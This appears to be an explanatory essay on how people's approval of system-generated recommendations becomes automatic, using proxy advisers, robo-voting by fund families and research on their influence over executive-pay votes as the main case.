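# When human approval of machine recommendations becomes automatic

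## How a shareholder vote passes through a proxy adviser and a pre-filled ballot

In many decisions now, an expert system proposes an answer and a person with formal authority approves it. The system may be a computer program or a firm of analysts working from a rulebook. For example, a programmer accepts code that an AI tool wrote, or an insurer's doctor signs a denial that software suggested. The person's approval is meant to be a check on the proposal, but it stops being one when the person approves whatever arrives. This can be hard to notice, because when the proposals are good, careful and careless approvers leave identical records.

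Shareholder voting has produced a long record of the problem. Asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money through mutual funds and similar accounts, vote at thousands of company meetings a year. Many of them buy help from a proxy adviser, a firm that researches the ballots, recommends how to vote and often casts the votes for its clients. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Their software gives the manager a ballot on which the recommended votes already stand, and some managers let it go in unread, a practice known as robo-voting. John Matsusaka and Chong Shu, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, put roughly a third of fund families in that class in 2021, inferring it from near-total agreement with advice or with management. (A fund family is all the funds that one asset manager runs.)

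### Who owns the shares and who votes them

A share in a public company normally carries a vote. Shareholders use it to elect directors, approve the auditor, accept or reject mergers and decide on proposals from other shareholders. In the United States they also vote on executive pay, in a non-binding vote called say on pay. Hardly anyone attends the meeting. Shareholders send in a ballot, or proxy, beforehand, which gives proxy advisers their name.

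Most American investors hold their shares through a bank or broker and vote by sending it an instruction form, according to *Shareholder Voting*, a US government guide for investors. People who invest through a fund usually have no say in how its shares are voted. *Asset Management Fundamentals* (2025), from the trade group SIFMA, explains that they gain and lose with the shares but have no voting rights in them, and that the fund's manager votes. Some funds have begun to let investors pick from a menu of voting policies. Under the older arrangement, described in Tsu and Wang's *Shareholder Engagement* (2026), the manager decides and often follows a proxy adviser. The Congressional Research Service's *Proxy Advisor Regulation* (2025) reports that institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, own more than 70 percent of the US stock market and vote at much higher rates than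 individuals do.

Most items on shareholder ballots are routine. The *2025 Annual Report Investment Stewardship* from Vanguard, one of the largest asset managers, lists 35,871 items at American companies, about three-quarters of them director elections or auditor approvals. Vanguard voted for 98 percent of management's director candidates and, after rounding, for every auditor. Only 241 items were shareholder proposals on environmental or social matters, the kind that makes the news, and Vanguard's funds backed none of them. Anyone working through these items would find few reasons to stop, and the director who deserves a vote against looks like all the others until someone opens the filing.

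Managers buy advice partly because many of them read a 2003 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as a duty to vote on everything. They also have many votes to cast. Congress introduced say on pay in 2010, shareholder proposals multiplied, and shareholders of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US index, now face more than 25,000 items a year, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. One analyst's reading of a company's documents can serve hundreds of clients, so buying the analysis costs a manager less than doing it. ISS's *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research and Analysis* (2024) reports about 1,600 clients and 51,500 meetings in a year. Testifying to Congress for Glass Lewis, Shostal (2023) said the firm had more than 1,300 institutional clients. Together, the two firms hold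 over 90 percent of the market.

### One ballot, from filing to public record

Suppose an American company holds its annual meeting on a Friday in May, and one item is the re-election of a director who sits on six boards. The company publishes its proxy statement, which contains the agenda and background on each item. Staff at ISS, a proxy adviser, collect data on clients' holdings, the list of upcoming meetings, and the documents for them. They tag every agenda item with a code for its type of issue, which helps them apply the right voting rule. Analysts then write the report, and at least one other person reviews it.

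The recommendation depends on the policy behind it. A benchmark recommendation follows the adviser's standard policy and is the same for every client. A client can instead set its own rules in advance, known as a custom policy, or choose a ready-made policy from the adviser's menu. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2024), which uses records from Glass Lewis's voting platform, gives board seats as an example. The Glass Lewis benchmark opposes a director who serves on more than five boards, while one of the firm's ready-made policies sets the limit at six, so a director on six boards is opposed only under the benchmark. Custom policies are widespread (ISS links about 90 percent of the shares it processes to them), and Glass Lewis plans to drop its standard guidelines from 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *Glass Lewis to Replace Benchmark Guidelines With Tailored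 Proxy Voting Policies* (2025).

In 2024, ISS delivered its benchmark reports on US meetings an average of 21.7 days ahead, so the report for the Friday meeting would arrive about three weeks before it. The platform then enters the recommended votes on the client's ballot, a step the SEC (2020) called "pre-population" in guidance to asset managers. The votes on this pre-filled ballot stand unless someone changes them.

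A member of the manager's staff can now open the ballot, read the report, check it against the company's own filing and change any vote. ISS's platform lets clients use their own criteria to flag meetings for review, and lets them change votes already cast until the cut-off. Glass Lewis's platform issues alerts on topics or companies that the client selects. Hu and colleagues learned from the firms that clients with custom policies can set far more elaborate alerts than clients on the benchmark policy, who mostly get basic ones, such as a warning when the benchmark opposes management. ISS STOXX's 2026 brochure, *Proxy Voting Services*, advertises the general approach as "exception-based processing to automate the routine tasks". This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but whoever sets the flags has to guess in advance where problems will arise.

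A company that dislikes a recommendation may also file a reply after the platform has filled in the ballot. The SEC's 2020 guidance said that a manager who learns of such a filing in good time would likely need to consider it before voting, if it could reasonably be expected to affect the vote. A manager whose ballots are submitted automatically needs a procedure for catching such filings.

With auto-submission, the platform casts the pre-filled ballot as it stands if nobody acts. Each client decides whether to switch the feature on and sets the submission date. Most funds in the Glass Lewis records from 2011 to 2017 chose four days before the meeting, so the ballot for the Friday meeting would go in on Monday. Most of the others either had their votes submitted as soon as the recommendation arrived, leaving no time for review, or left the feature off.

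A vote cast without reading the papers counts as much as any other. US funds publish their votes once a year on Form N-PX, which covers July to June; Vanguard's *Annual Report of Proxy Voting Record of Registered Management Investment Companies* for the year to June 2018 is a typical example. The form records how the fund voted but not whether anyone read the papers, and researchers usually have no other evidence.

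### Five minutes an item

An example with invented numbers shows the time pressure on the staff who cast an asset manager's votes. Four staff have 20,000 ballot items to vote on in a season of 60 working days. At seven hours a day, the team has 4 × 60 × 7 = 1,680 hours, or 100,800 minutes, which leaves about five minutes an item. That is enough time to skim the adviser's summary, but far too little to analyse a pay plan and compare it with those of similar companies. If the team spent an hour on each of 500 hard items, it would have a little over three and a half minutes for each of the remaining 19,500.

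Vanguard's load is far heavier. In the year to June 2018 it voted on 168,786 proposals at 19,357 meetings, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Vanguard Investment Stewardship Report Highlights the Investor’s Focus on the Major Components*. At five minutes per proposal, that would take about 14,000 hours, or 33 to 34 people doing nothing else for the same 60 days. By 2025 Vanguard's count had reached 190,710.

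Counting by item somewhat exaggerates the burden, because one reading of the proxy statement serves for every item at a meeting, and Vanguard's 2018 figures work out at nearly nine items a meeting. At that ratio, the invented team has about three-quarters of an hour for each meeting, which is tight but plausible for a company where nothing is wrong. At the proxy adviser ISS, about 420 full-time research staff covered 51,500 meetings in 2024, or about 120 each, with help from a separate data team and seasonal workers.

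### Proposer, default, approver, and the person they act for

Four elements of this chain recur wherever people approve what a system proposes. The proxy adviser is the proposer, because it recommends how to vote, even though others may have put the item on the agenda. The default is what happens if nobody acts. The asset manager is the approver, who can change the vote and has to answer for it. The fourth element is the person on whose behalf the manager approves, here a saver with money in the fund. In the SEC's 2019 *Statement at the Open Meeting on Commission Guidance and Interpretation*, a commissioner argued that these savers are the investors the regulator has to protect, since they gain or lose by the votes. It is also hard for them to find out how the approval came about.

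The same advice has different force under different defaults, so the default should be considered separately from the proposer. A manager who does nothing casts no vote when auto-submission is off, but votes as the adviser recommends when it is on. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, said in a January 2026 speech published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a manager can always override the default, but everyone knows how much effort overriding any default takes.

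Proxy advisers are firms whose staff apply written policies with the help of software. Glass Lewis' *Custom Policies to Advance Your Stewardship Goals* describes how its analysts turn a client's policy into rules in an application, and how colleagues review and test the changes. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026) reports that Glass Lewis has been adding AI to its research and is spending more on it this year. Still, the voting evidence mostly concerns advice that people produced. Approving that advice resembles approving an AI's recommendation because, in both cases, someone short of time faces a competent-looking proposal that will go through unless they object.

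### Agreeing, being moved, and not looking

Arguments about proxy advisers tend to conflate three things. One is agreement. If a director skipped half the board's meetings, the adviser recommends a vote against the director and the manager votes that way, though each might well have done so independently. The Congressional Research Service gives two more reasons why agreement is weak evidence of influence. Advisers write their policies with client input, and clients may choose an adviser whose views they already share.

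A manager can be influenced by a proxy adviser without approving its recommendations automatically. For example, a manager might read the adviser's report, learn that a bonus plan rewards executives for targets they had already met, and vote against the plan, which it would otherwise have supported. Managers pay advisers for this influence, and a heavily influenced vote can still be carefully considered.

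Approval is empty only when nobody reviews the ballot. Hu and colleagues point out that the platform can fill in a ballot under a custom policy, depart from the adviser's benchmark recommendations, and submit it without review. A vote against those recommendations therefore doesn't prove that anyone read the ballot.

Approving a pre-filled ballot without reviewing it can be sensible, because review costs money and a single fund's vote rarely decides anything. The average fund in the Glass Lewis records held $1.9 million of shares in a typical company. Suppose, with invented odds, that a bad decision would cost 1 percent of that, or $19,000, that reading the papers has a one in twenty chance of correcting the fund's vote, and that this vote has a one in a thousand chance of settling the result. The expected gain from reading is then 95 cents. Sums like this support a defence of robo-voting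 that Matsusaka and Shu describe on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which is that it lets funds with little information vote their preferences cheaply.

The case for skipping the reading is weaker for a whole fund family. The institutions in the Glass Lewis records ran 44 funds on average, and one reading can serve every fund that holds the company, so the benefit grows with no extra reading. Each manager's calculation also leaves out what happens if every manager reasons this way, which is that nobody independently checks the recommendation for mistakes. Hu and colleagues raise a similar concern about custom policies, because a vote pools the knowledge of many shareholders only if they bring some knowledge of their own.

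A fund can delegate its votes openly. In April 2020 the staff of SCERS, a public pension fund, asked its board to let ISS continue voting the fund's shares for three years under the ISS benchmark policy, according to SCERS's *Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2020). The trustees had a real decision to make about the adviser and the rules, but their approval did not check any of the votes that followed. A custom policy works similarly, except that the rules include more of the client's own judgment.

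The test is stricter for a check on the particular proposal. An approval is a real review if the approver could have found a reason to refuse and would have acted on it. This takes time, information and competence, as well as the authority and incentive to act. An analyst who must defend to a committee every departure from the advice may spot a problem and still let it pass. The test doesn't require a quota of refusals, since a real reviewer who receives excellent advice might approve everything for months.

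Whether approval is automatic depends on what the approver would have done with a bad proposal, which a list of votes cannot show. Manual submission, where a person casts the ballot, is a better guide to whether someone reviewed the vote than agreement with the adviser, though people can click through a ballot without reading it. Public filings do not show whether a person cast the ballot, only how often a fund and its adviser agreed, so researchers started by counting agreement.

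## Counting the funds that vote exactly as advised

To measure how often a fund follows its proxy adviser, a researcher has to know who the adviser is. Form N-PX, the public record of a fund's votes, does not name the adviser, and advisers keep their client lists secret. Early counts therefore compared every fund's votes with ISS's recommendations, whether or not the fund bought ISS's advice. Shu (2020), in *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence*, used the layout of the forms to identify funds' advisers.

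### Telling the adviser from the paperwork

In the years Shu studied, the SEC made funds report their votes but did not prescribe a table format or wording for the items. Funds usually leave this paperwork to a voting platform. The three dominant platforms are ProxyExchange, owned by ISS; Viewpoint, owned by Glass Lewis; and ProxyEdge, owned by the technology firm Broadridge. Each platform formats and words the items in its own way. For example, the fifth proposal at Apple's 2019 annual meeting appears as "Disclose Board Diversity and Qualification" on the form of the asset manager BlackRock, and as "A shareholder proposal entitled True Diversity Board Policy" on JP Morgan's.

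Some clients also display their votes on web pages that the platforms run, with the same layouts and descriptions. Shu matched the forms to these pages to find each fund's platform, then inferred that a fund on ISS's platform buys ISS's advice, and likewise for Glass Lewis. By this method, ISS served 134 fund families in 2017, with 63 percent of the mutual fund market by assets, and Glass Lewis served 27, with 28 percent.

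The inference has gaps. A big manager may vote through one adviser's platform but buy research from both. The Broadridge format doesn't indicate the adviser, though its users made up only about 5 percent of the market. Vanguard files in its own format, and Shu had to learn from Vanguard's prospectus that it bought advice from both firms. But the method lets researchers ask how many of ISS's customers follow its recommendations, whereas earlier totals included funds that took another firm's advice or none.

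### What 99 percent agreement means

Because so many ballot items are routine, almost any two voters will agree on most of them. Suppose an adviser opposes management on 80 of 1,000 items and supports it on the other 920. A fund that always backs management, without ever reading the adviser's reports, agrees with the adviser 92 percent of the time. The fund would have to follow at least 30 of the 80 objections to reach 95 percent agreement, 70 to reach 99 percent, and 79 to reach 99.9 percent.

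The fund's votes on the other 920 items give almost no evidence of whether it is following anyone. Items like these make up most of real ballots. ISS and management agreed on 89 percent of the director elections in Shu's data and 86 percent of the say-on-pay votes. Alliance Advisors, a firm that helps companies win shareholder votes, examined how 15 large investors voted in 2025 at companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed firms. Twelve of them agreed with at least 99 percent of ISS's favourable recommendations. All twelve could have done their own research and reached the same result, because ISS had no objection to these items.

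Shu therefore counted only the items where ISS and management disagreed. An ISS customer qualifies as a robo-voter only if it sides with ISS on more than 99.9 percent of these, which in the example means all 80. The asset manager AQR agreed with ISS on 99.9 percent of all items but on 97.5 percent of the disputed ones, so it did not qualify. Even by this strict test, the share of ISS's customers who robo-voted rose from 12 percent in 2006 to 23 percent in 2017.

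The 31 fund families in the 2017 group managed $213 billion, or about 1.6 percent of the $13.4 trillion managed by all of ISS's fund customers. Another 30 families, which bought advice from neither of the two big firms, followed management just as closely.

Shu told the SEC that the 23 percent would not read a company's reply to ISS's advice even if they had the chance. The voting data don't establish that. These families practically never sided with management against ISS, as one would expect if nobody was reading, but a family whose own voting rules happened to match ISS's would have the same record.

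### A third of the families, 2 percent of the votes

Matsusaka and Shu then applied the method to more than 65 million votes that 14,582 mutual funds cast from 2008 to 2021. As they explain on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they went back to counting all items, and classed a fund family as a robo-voter in a given year if 99 percent of its votes matched the recommendations of its adviser or of management. In 2021, 22 percent of families robo-voted with ISS, 4 percent with Glass Lewis and 6 percent with management. The total was 33 percent because of rounding. Customers of ISS and Glass Lewis robo-voted at almost the same rate. Robo-voting grew modestly between 2009 and 2013 and then held roughly steady.

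With the cutoff at 99.9 percent, the total falls to 20 percent of families. The families that drop out had departed from the advice between two and ten times per thousand items. A person or a rule made those exceptions, so it would be wrong to assume that the whole third votes with no one involved.

Robo-voting families tend to be small. In recent years they cast around 2 percent of the shares voted, and in 2021 those following ISS cast 1.1 percent. A bloc of 2 percent can change the result only when the vote is close, and most corporate elections are far more lopsided than 60 to 40. Matsusaka and Shu found that the winning margin was smaller than the robo-voters' share in fewer than 2 percent of elections. Even then, the robo-voters may not have decided the result, because some followed ISS, some Glass Lewis and some management.

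This is good evidence that robo-voting by mutual funds rarely decides who wins. But the two researchers point out that close elections may have the biggest effect on how companies are run. Two percent of the roughly 25,000 items a year at Russell 3000 companies would still be about 500. The finding also covers only outcomes, so it doesn't show whether anyone checked the votes.

### Which funds depart from the advice

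Iliev and Lowry (2013), in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, found that about a quarter of mutual funds voted as their adviser, ISS, recommended on nearly everything over five years, while many others frequently voted against its advice on contentious items. They explain the difference by cost, since large funds and funds from the five biggest families can spread the expense of reading the proposals over more money. Funds that trade rarely also have more to gain, because they are likely to still own the shares when the vote takes effect.

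Iliev and Lowry combined six characteristics of this kind into a measure of how actively a fund votes. Passive funds in this sense are passive voters and need not be index funds. On contentious pay votes, passive funds followed ISS 86 percent of the time and active funds 15 percent. On contentious governance votes, the figures were 77 and 19 percent.

A low rate of agreement with ISS does not prove that funds considered their votes, either. When ISS opposes management, a fund that backs management by reflex will disagree with ISS every time. The funds' later trades are better evidence of attention. Funds that had voted against ISS's recommendation, or had ended up on the losing side, were significantly more likely to sell their shares in the next quarter.

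Active funds disagreed with ISS most on issues where ISS opposes management at nearly every company. Iliev and Lowry suggest that ISS saves money by applying one rule to all companies, while a fund with substantial money at stake has reason to examine each case. They found no sign that disagreement depended on how much information was available about the company. If they are right, a second reader is most useful on issues where the proposer applies a blunt rule, and those issues are fairly easy to identify in advance.

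It is less clear whether reading the ballots improves a fund's returns. In the 2013 account, the most passive voters earned somewhat lower returns, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Iliev and Lowry published the study in a journal in 2015, they reported higher risk-adjusted returns for active voters. A well-staffed fund might both pick better shares and read its ballots, so the reading may not be what raises returns.

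Shu's results mostly fit the cost explanation, since larger fund families were less likely to robo-vote with ISS. Families that offered an index fund were about 10 percent more likely to robo-vote with ISS than those that didn't. An index fund aims to match the market, so improving a company that its rivals also own gives it little advantage over them.

### Other counts, and why the totals differ

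The American Council for Capital Formation (ACCF), a think tank that Matsusaka and Shu describe as corporate-funded, published a more alarming figure. Its general counsel, Doyle (2018), identified 175 asset managers with more than $5 trillion that had voted with ISS over 95 percent of the time. This is a weak test because, in the example of 1,000 items, a fund could reject 50 of the adviser's 80 objections and still agree with the adviser on 95 percent of the items. At a 99 percent threshold, the list shrinks to 82 managers with $1.3 trillion, according to Placenti, a corporate lawyer who wrote a paper on the subject for the ACCF.

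Placenti does make one good point, that the 82 firms agreed with ISS almost as often on shareholder proposals as on management proposals, even though shareholder proposals are less routine. The asset manager Blackstone, for example, matched ISS on 100 percent of both. Placenti also argues that a lack of resources cannot be the reason, because large and small firms appear equally on the list. But the list contains only firms that agreed with ISS, so it cannot show whether size matters without a comparison to firms that did not. Shu made that comparison and found that size did matter.

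Rose, a law professor writing for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, counted 114 robo-voting institutions in 2020, again with about $5 trillion. To qualify, an institution had to vote on at least 100 resolutions and match 99.5 percent of an adviser's recommendations to vote "for". The test oddly leaves out recommendations to vote "against". If all 80 objections in the example were advice to vote against management's own proposals, a fund that always backed management would match all 920 "for" recommendations and count as a robo-voter.

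Rose's individual cases are more useful than the total. Segall Bryant & Hamill, a Chicago manager, agreed with ISS 97.2 percent of the time in 2019. It then rewrote its policy to follow ISS's guidelines on most issues, and agreement rose to 99.7 percent. Stone Ridge Asset Management's policy allowed it to override ISS when its portfolio managers recommended doing so, yet its votes matched ISS's advice 100 percent of the time in both 2019 and 2020.

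| Count | Votes covered | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iliev and Lowry | US mutual funds over five years | Match ISS on nearly all items | About 25% of funds |
| Shu | ISS's mutual fund customers, 2017 | Match ISS on over 99.9% of disputed items | 23% of customers |
| Matsusaka and Shu, CLS Blue Sky Blog | US fund families, 2021 | Match adviser or management on 99% of all items | 33% of families |
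| Matsusaka and Shu, CLS Blue Sky Blog | US fund families, 2021 | The same, at 99.9% | 20% of families |
| Doyle | Asset managers and pension funds, up to 2018 | Match ISS on over 95% of items | 175 institutions |
| Placenti | Asset managers and pension funds, up to 2018 | Match ISS on 99% of items | 82 institutions |
| Rose | Asset managers and pension funds, 2020 | Match 99.5% of an adviser's "for" recommendations | 114 institutions |

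The counts differ partly because the studies use different cutoffs and partly because they cover different investors. The ACCF and Rose used Proxy Insight, a commercial database that includes pension funds, while Form N-PX data for those years covers only mutual funds and similar vehicles. The Virginia Retirement System is on the ACCF's list, and the Teacher Retirement System of Texas, one of Rose's cases, matched ISS's recommendations on every vote.

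The dollar figures are the least comparable. Shu's 31 families managed $213 billion, against the $5 trillion in the other two counts, which used looser tests on a wider group. A manager's total also doesn't measure how many votes it casts, since it can include bonds and other assets that carry none. Growth over time is also less certain than the level. Rose, citing Shu's research, reports that 5 percent of ISS customers followed its advice almost entirely in 2007, which is hard to reconcile with the 12 percent that Shu reported to the SEC for 2006.

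### The "red herring" reply, and what agreement misses

At an SEC roundtable in 2018, the general counsel of one asset manager said that robo-voting was "a red herring. It doesn't exist." The head of ISS said that 87 percent of the shares it voted were voted under clients' custom policies, and the head of Glass Lewis put customised voting at 80 percent or more. *Funds and Proxy Voting*, by the Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund managers, likewise maintains that they "don't automatically follow anyone's recommendations". It adds that 81 percent of management proposals are routine, so their votes would often match anyone's recommendations.

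The point about routine items is correct, and it is a fair objection to the ACCF's 95 percent, but not to Shu's count, which leaves those items out. The advisers' figures don't contradict Shu's count either, because they are shares of the votes cast. If 87 percent of ISS's volume followed custom policies, the remaining 13 percent could easily include many small fund families that together cast about 2 percent of all votes. Funds' overall voting behavior also cannot rule out that some funds robo-vote.

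Matsusaka and Shu think their own estimates are too low. They had no data on pension funds, where they suspect robo-voting is substantial. They also could not detect partial robo-voting, in which a fund reviews a few issues itself and follows the adviser on the rest. Suppose a fund in the 1,000-item example studies 20 of the adviser's 80 objections, rejects 12 of them, and submits the other 980 items unread. It agrees with the adviser 98.8 percent of the time, so it falls below even the 99 percent cutoff, although nobody looked at 98 percent of its votes.

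Something similar happens at the top of the industry. Shu cites BlackRock's head of corporate governance, who explained that its analysts did not comb through every shareholder proposal but took one up once a proxy adviser had identified an issue. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also means that the adviser decides what the approver looks at, so a bad proposal that the adviser misses may reach the vote without BlackRock's analysts examining it. This reliance can't be seen in either kind of count, because BlackRock may well disagree with its advisers on the proposals it does examine.

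Another approach measures how fast votes arrive. Four law firms, including Placenti's, asked 100 companies what had happened after a proxy adviser opposed them. Thirty-five had faced such a recommendation in 2016 or 2017. For 2017, they reported that an average of 19.3 percent of the total vote matched ISS's advice and arrived within three business days of it. Placenti concedes that the sample was small and not random, and the companies that answered had a grievance. A manager who had already read the company's filing and was waiting only for the adviser's report could also vote quickly. Still, that share is about ten times what the robo-voting families cast, so there could be much more hasty approval outside the group that Matsusaka and Shu could count.

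### Votes since 2021

The whole-ballot figures from Matsusaka and Shu end in 2021. *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) examines say-on-pay votes at 7,021 annual meetings from 2023 to 2025. Small mutual funds were again more likely than large ones to match ISS's recommendations at least 99 percent of the time. New disclosure rules also let the researchers see votes by hedge funds, private-wealth managers, banks and other institutions that do not file as mutual funds. In 2025 these institutions voted shares worth $22 trillion, compared with $9 trillion for mutual funds, so the earlier research had covered the smaller part of institutional voting.

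Counting has become harder in one respect, because ISS no longer makes its recommendations publicly available as data. Iliev and Lowry relied on recommendations reconstructed from institutions' votes and how often each institution tends to follow ISS. The reconstruction is 99.6 percent accurate in years when the true recommendations are known. But a 99 percent cutoff lets a fund depart from ISS on only 1 percent of its votes, and reconstruction errors could account for a good part of that 1 percent.

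The new count also includes investors with as few as ten say-on-pay votes in a year, for whom 99 percent agreement means agreeing on every vote. ISS supported about 90 percent of the pay plans in the data. If its objections fell at random, an investor with ten votes would have a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of holding no company whose plan ISS opposed, and could then match ISS perfectly by always voting with management.

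Outside mutual funds, always voting with management is more common than always following a proxy adviser. Among private-wealth managers who voted on at least ten pay plans, 63 percent backed management practically every time. Iliev and Lowry attribute the difference to what is easiest for each kind of investor. Mutual funds have to vote and usually have a proxy adviser's recommendations, so small funds follow them. Other institutions are less likely to subscribe to an adviser and can usually skip the vote. When small ones do vote without research, they tend to side with management.

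## Votes on executive pay: what recommendations change and what is lost

Counting the votes that match a recommendation can't show whether the recommendation changed any of them. In a study sent to the SEC, which covered 2,020 say-on-pay votes, finance professors Malenko and Shen (2018) report that the pay plans ISS supported in 2010 and 2011 won 93 percent of the vote on average, while the plans it opposed won 69 percent. Some of this 24-point gap could come from ISS's influence, but, as ISS argued to European regulators in 2012, some could come from investors who would have rejected the plans anyway.

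Early estimates that allowed for this were low. Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, estimated that an ISS recommendation shifts only 6 to 10 percent of votes, after accounting for the company facts that matter to investors. But they assumed that individual investors vote as institutions would if ISS did not exist. Larcker and Tayan (2024) cite later research in which ISS's opposition was associated with a 51 percent difference in support among institutions and only 2 percent among individuals. This gap suggests influence, since institutions buy the advice, but the two groups may also have different views on pay.

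### Companies on either side of a cutoff

The cleanest test of what recommendations change would be for ISS to make some of them at random. A screening rule that ISS used in 2010 and 2011 came close to doing this. ISS compared each company's one-year and three-year total shareholder returns (dividends plus the change in share price) with the industry median. If both were below the median, ISS examined the pay plan in depth. Otherwise, the plan was likely to get a favourable recommendation without a close look.

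Suppose two retailers both trailed the median one-year return by six points. Over three years, one beat the median by half a point and the other missed it by half a point. Only the second gets the in-depth review, although a one-point difference in return doesn't show which company has the better pay plan.

Malenko and Shen compared companies just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Just below it, ISS opposed about 20 percentage points more of the plans, and average support was about 5 points lower. This means that about 20 of every 100 companies just below the cutoff received a negative recommendation they would have escaped just above it, while the other 80 would have had the same recommendation on either side. If those 20 account for the whole fall in average support, they lost an average of 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25 points each. A regression on the 403 votes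 closest to the cutoff, where ISS's opposition rose from 10 to 25 percent of plans, also gives about 25 points.

The method would fail if investors themselves treated the industry median as a cutoff, or if pay plans differed across it. Malenko and Shen found no sign of either. Support for directors at the same companies in the same years did not jump at the cutoff, and neither did support for pay plans in 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule. Pay packages, company size and Glass Lewis's recommendations were similar on both sides. A company could also hardly arrange to land just above the cutoff, because the cutoff depends on the share prices of other companies in its industry.

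The 25-point estimate is rough. In the sample of 403 votes, the cutoff's effect on ISS's recommendations was too weak to pass a standard statistical test. Wider samples passed the test and gave similar estimates, but the true effect could be well above or below 25 points. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko, 2016) also warns against assuming the same effect for other kinds of proposal, for companies far from the cutoff or for later years.

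Taken at face value, the estimate implies that ISS caused almost all of the raw gap in support. If many investors had independently disliked the same plans as ISS, the raw gap would be larger than the part ISS caused. So either few investors did their own research, or those who did found faults unrelated to the ones ISS found. Malenko and Shen can't tell which. Like Iliev and Lowry, they lean toward the idea that large shareholders study each company while ISS applies general rules.

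ISS's opposition seldom defeats a pay plan, and only 29 of the 256 plans it opposed lost. But the vote is advisory, and boards respond to how large the opposition is. Research that Malenko and Shen cite found that more than 70 percent of US companies with at least 30 percent of the vote against them later changed their pay policies. A plan that starts with 93 percent support and loses 25 points falls in that range.

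A quarter of the votes is also far more than the robo-voting fund families could shift, since they account for only about 2 percent of the shares voted. Most of the shift must come from investors outside the mutual fund records, such as pension funds, and from managers who follow ISS on pay but not on everything. Some of them will have read ISS's report and found it convincing.

Other results in the study make it doubtful that careful reading explains most of the effect. ISS's opposition lowered support for a plan by 41 points where institutional ownership was spread among many holders, and by 21 points where it was concentrated, so the investors with the least reason to do research seem to have changed their votes the most. Malenko and Shen also looked at plans near the cutoff that ISS supported. ISS had reviewed the plans below the cutoff in depth before supporting them, but had usually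 not looked closely at those above it. Investors gave both kinds of plan the same support. Either the in-depth review revealed little, or most investors accepted the recommendation without asking what it was based on.

### Funds that join or leave ISS

Shu inferred each fund family's adviser from its filings, then compared ISS's customers with other investors voting on the same item. Because both groups vote on the same director or pay plan, its quality can't explain a difference between them. When ISS opposed a director, its customers were 21 percentage points more likely than other investors to vote against. For pay plans the difference was 20 points, and it grew from 18 points in 2012 to 26 in 2017.

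Customers might already differ from other investors, since a fund that is tough on pay may choose an adviser that is tough on pay. Shu therefore compared how the same fund families voted before and after they changed adviser. Thirty-two families joined ISS during the period and 46 left. On contentious director elections, a family's agreement with ISS rose by 22 points on joining and fell by 20 on leaving. If customers had agreed with ISS only because of fixed views, their agreement would not have changed when they joined or left. A family might still have switched because its views had changed, but Shu also got similar results after pairing customers with non-customers of similar size and age that cast a similar number of votes.

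Shu's figures and the 25 points from the cutoff study measure different things. Shu's compare customers with everyone else, so they leave out any effect that ISS has on investors who hear of its recommendation without buying it. They also count each fund family once, however many shares it votes.

Shu found that ISS's customers followed its recommendations more closely when share prices had been volatile in the month or two before the meeting, and that ISS's influence spiked during the 2008 financial crisis. Shu's preferred explanation is that managers were busy with their portfolios and had less time for ballots. This seems likelier than ISS making better arguments about pay plans when markets are turbulent.

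### Pay plans written to suit the adviser

Recommendations that change votes do harm only if the advice is worse than the judgement it replaces. Harm could arise in the boardroom, because directors can also read ISS's policies and change a pay plan before ISS judges it. In early March 2011, Disney urged its shareholders to disregard ISS's objection to its pay plan. On 18 March it removed the feature that ISS disliked, and ISS switched to a favourable recommendation the same day.

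Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015), in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, concluded that pay changes made to satisfy proxy advisers tend to cost shareholders money. In a 2013 draft, Larcker and colleagues examined 2,008 companies facing their first mandatory say-on-pay vote. They read 733 announcements of pay changes from the eight months before the companies published their ballots, and identified those that the advisers' policies clearly favour, such as share awards that depend on performance targets. The 275 companies that made these changes were more likely than the rest to have pay out of line with performance, and investors who tend to follow ISS held more of their shares. Both findings suggest that the boards were trying to avoid a negative recommendation.

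On the day of the announcement, share prices did 0.44 percent worse for each change of this kind, after adjustment for market movements. That is roughly $5 million for the median company in the sample, which was worth about $1.2 billion. Other pay changes produced no clear reaction.

Larcker and colleagues trace the loss to the funds. A fund that buys advice mainly to satisfy its duty to vote will not pay extra for accuracy, so the adviser has little reason to study each company and applies cheap general rules. Boards adapt to these rules because so many votes depend on them. If this account is right, approval without review affects the proposals as well as the votes, since a board can win the vote by meeting the adviser's criteria whether or not they suit the company.

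The price evidence is suggestive at best. Similar pay changes announced between 2006 and 2010 had no effect on share prices, as one would expect if the coming vote was the cause, but the difference between the two periods falls just short of statistical significance. Investors may also have sold because they thought the announcement meant the board expected trouble.

Pressure from ISS can also do some good. After a weak say-on-pay vote, ISS checks whether the board has sought shareholders' views. Dey, Starkweather and White (2024), in *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement*, compared companies near the level of support that triggers this check. Companies subject to the check quickly began engaging more with their shareholders and kept it up, and shareholders appeared to value it. An earlier version of the paper adds that these companies changed their pay in line with the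 feedback and benefited economically. In these cases ISS was pushing boards to listen to shareholders, whereas the boards in the 2011 sample were apparently matching ISS's own written policies.

The quality of advice probably varies with the effort behind it. Malenko and Shen cite evidence that ISS's recommendations in contested board elections are informative about whether the challengers would add value. Such contests are rare, and Larcker and colleagues note that advisers assign them to more experienced teams.

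### Advised funds and funds that read for themselves

Share prices are an incomplete test, because some investors also care about goals such as environmental protection. Matsusaka and Shu (2022), in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, asked instead whether advice leads funds to vote as they would have after doing their own reading. They used the visitor logs of Edgar, the SEC's public database of company filings, and counted a fund family as informed about a company if it had downloaded the company's proxy statement before the meeting.

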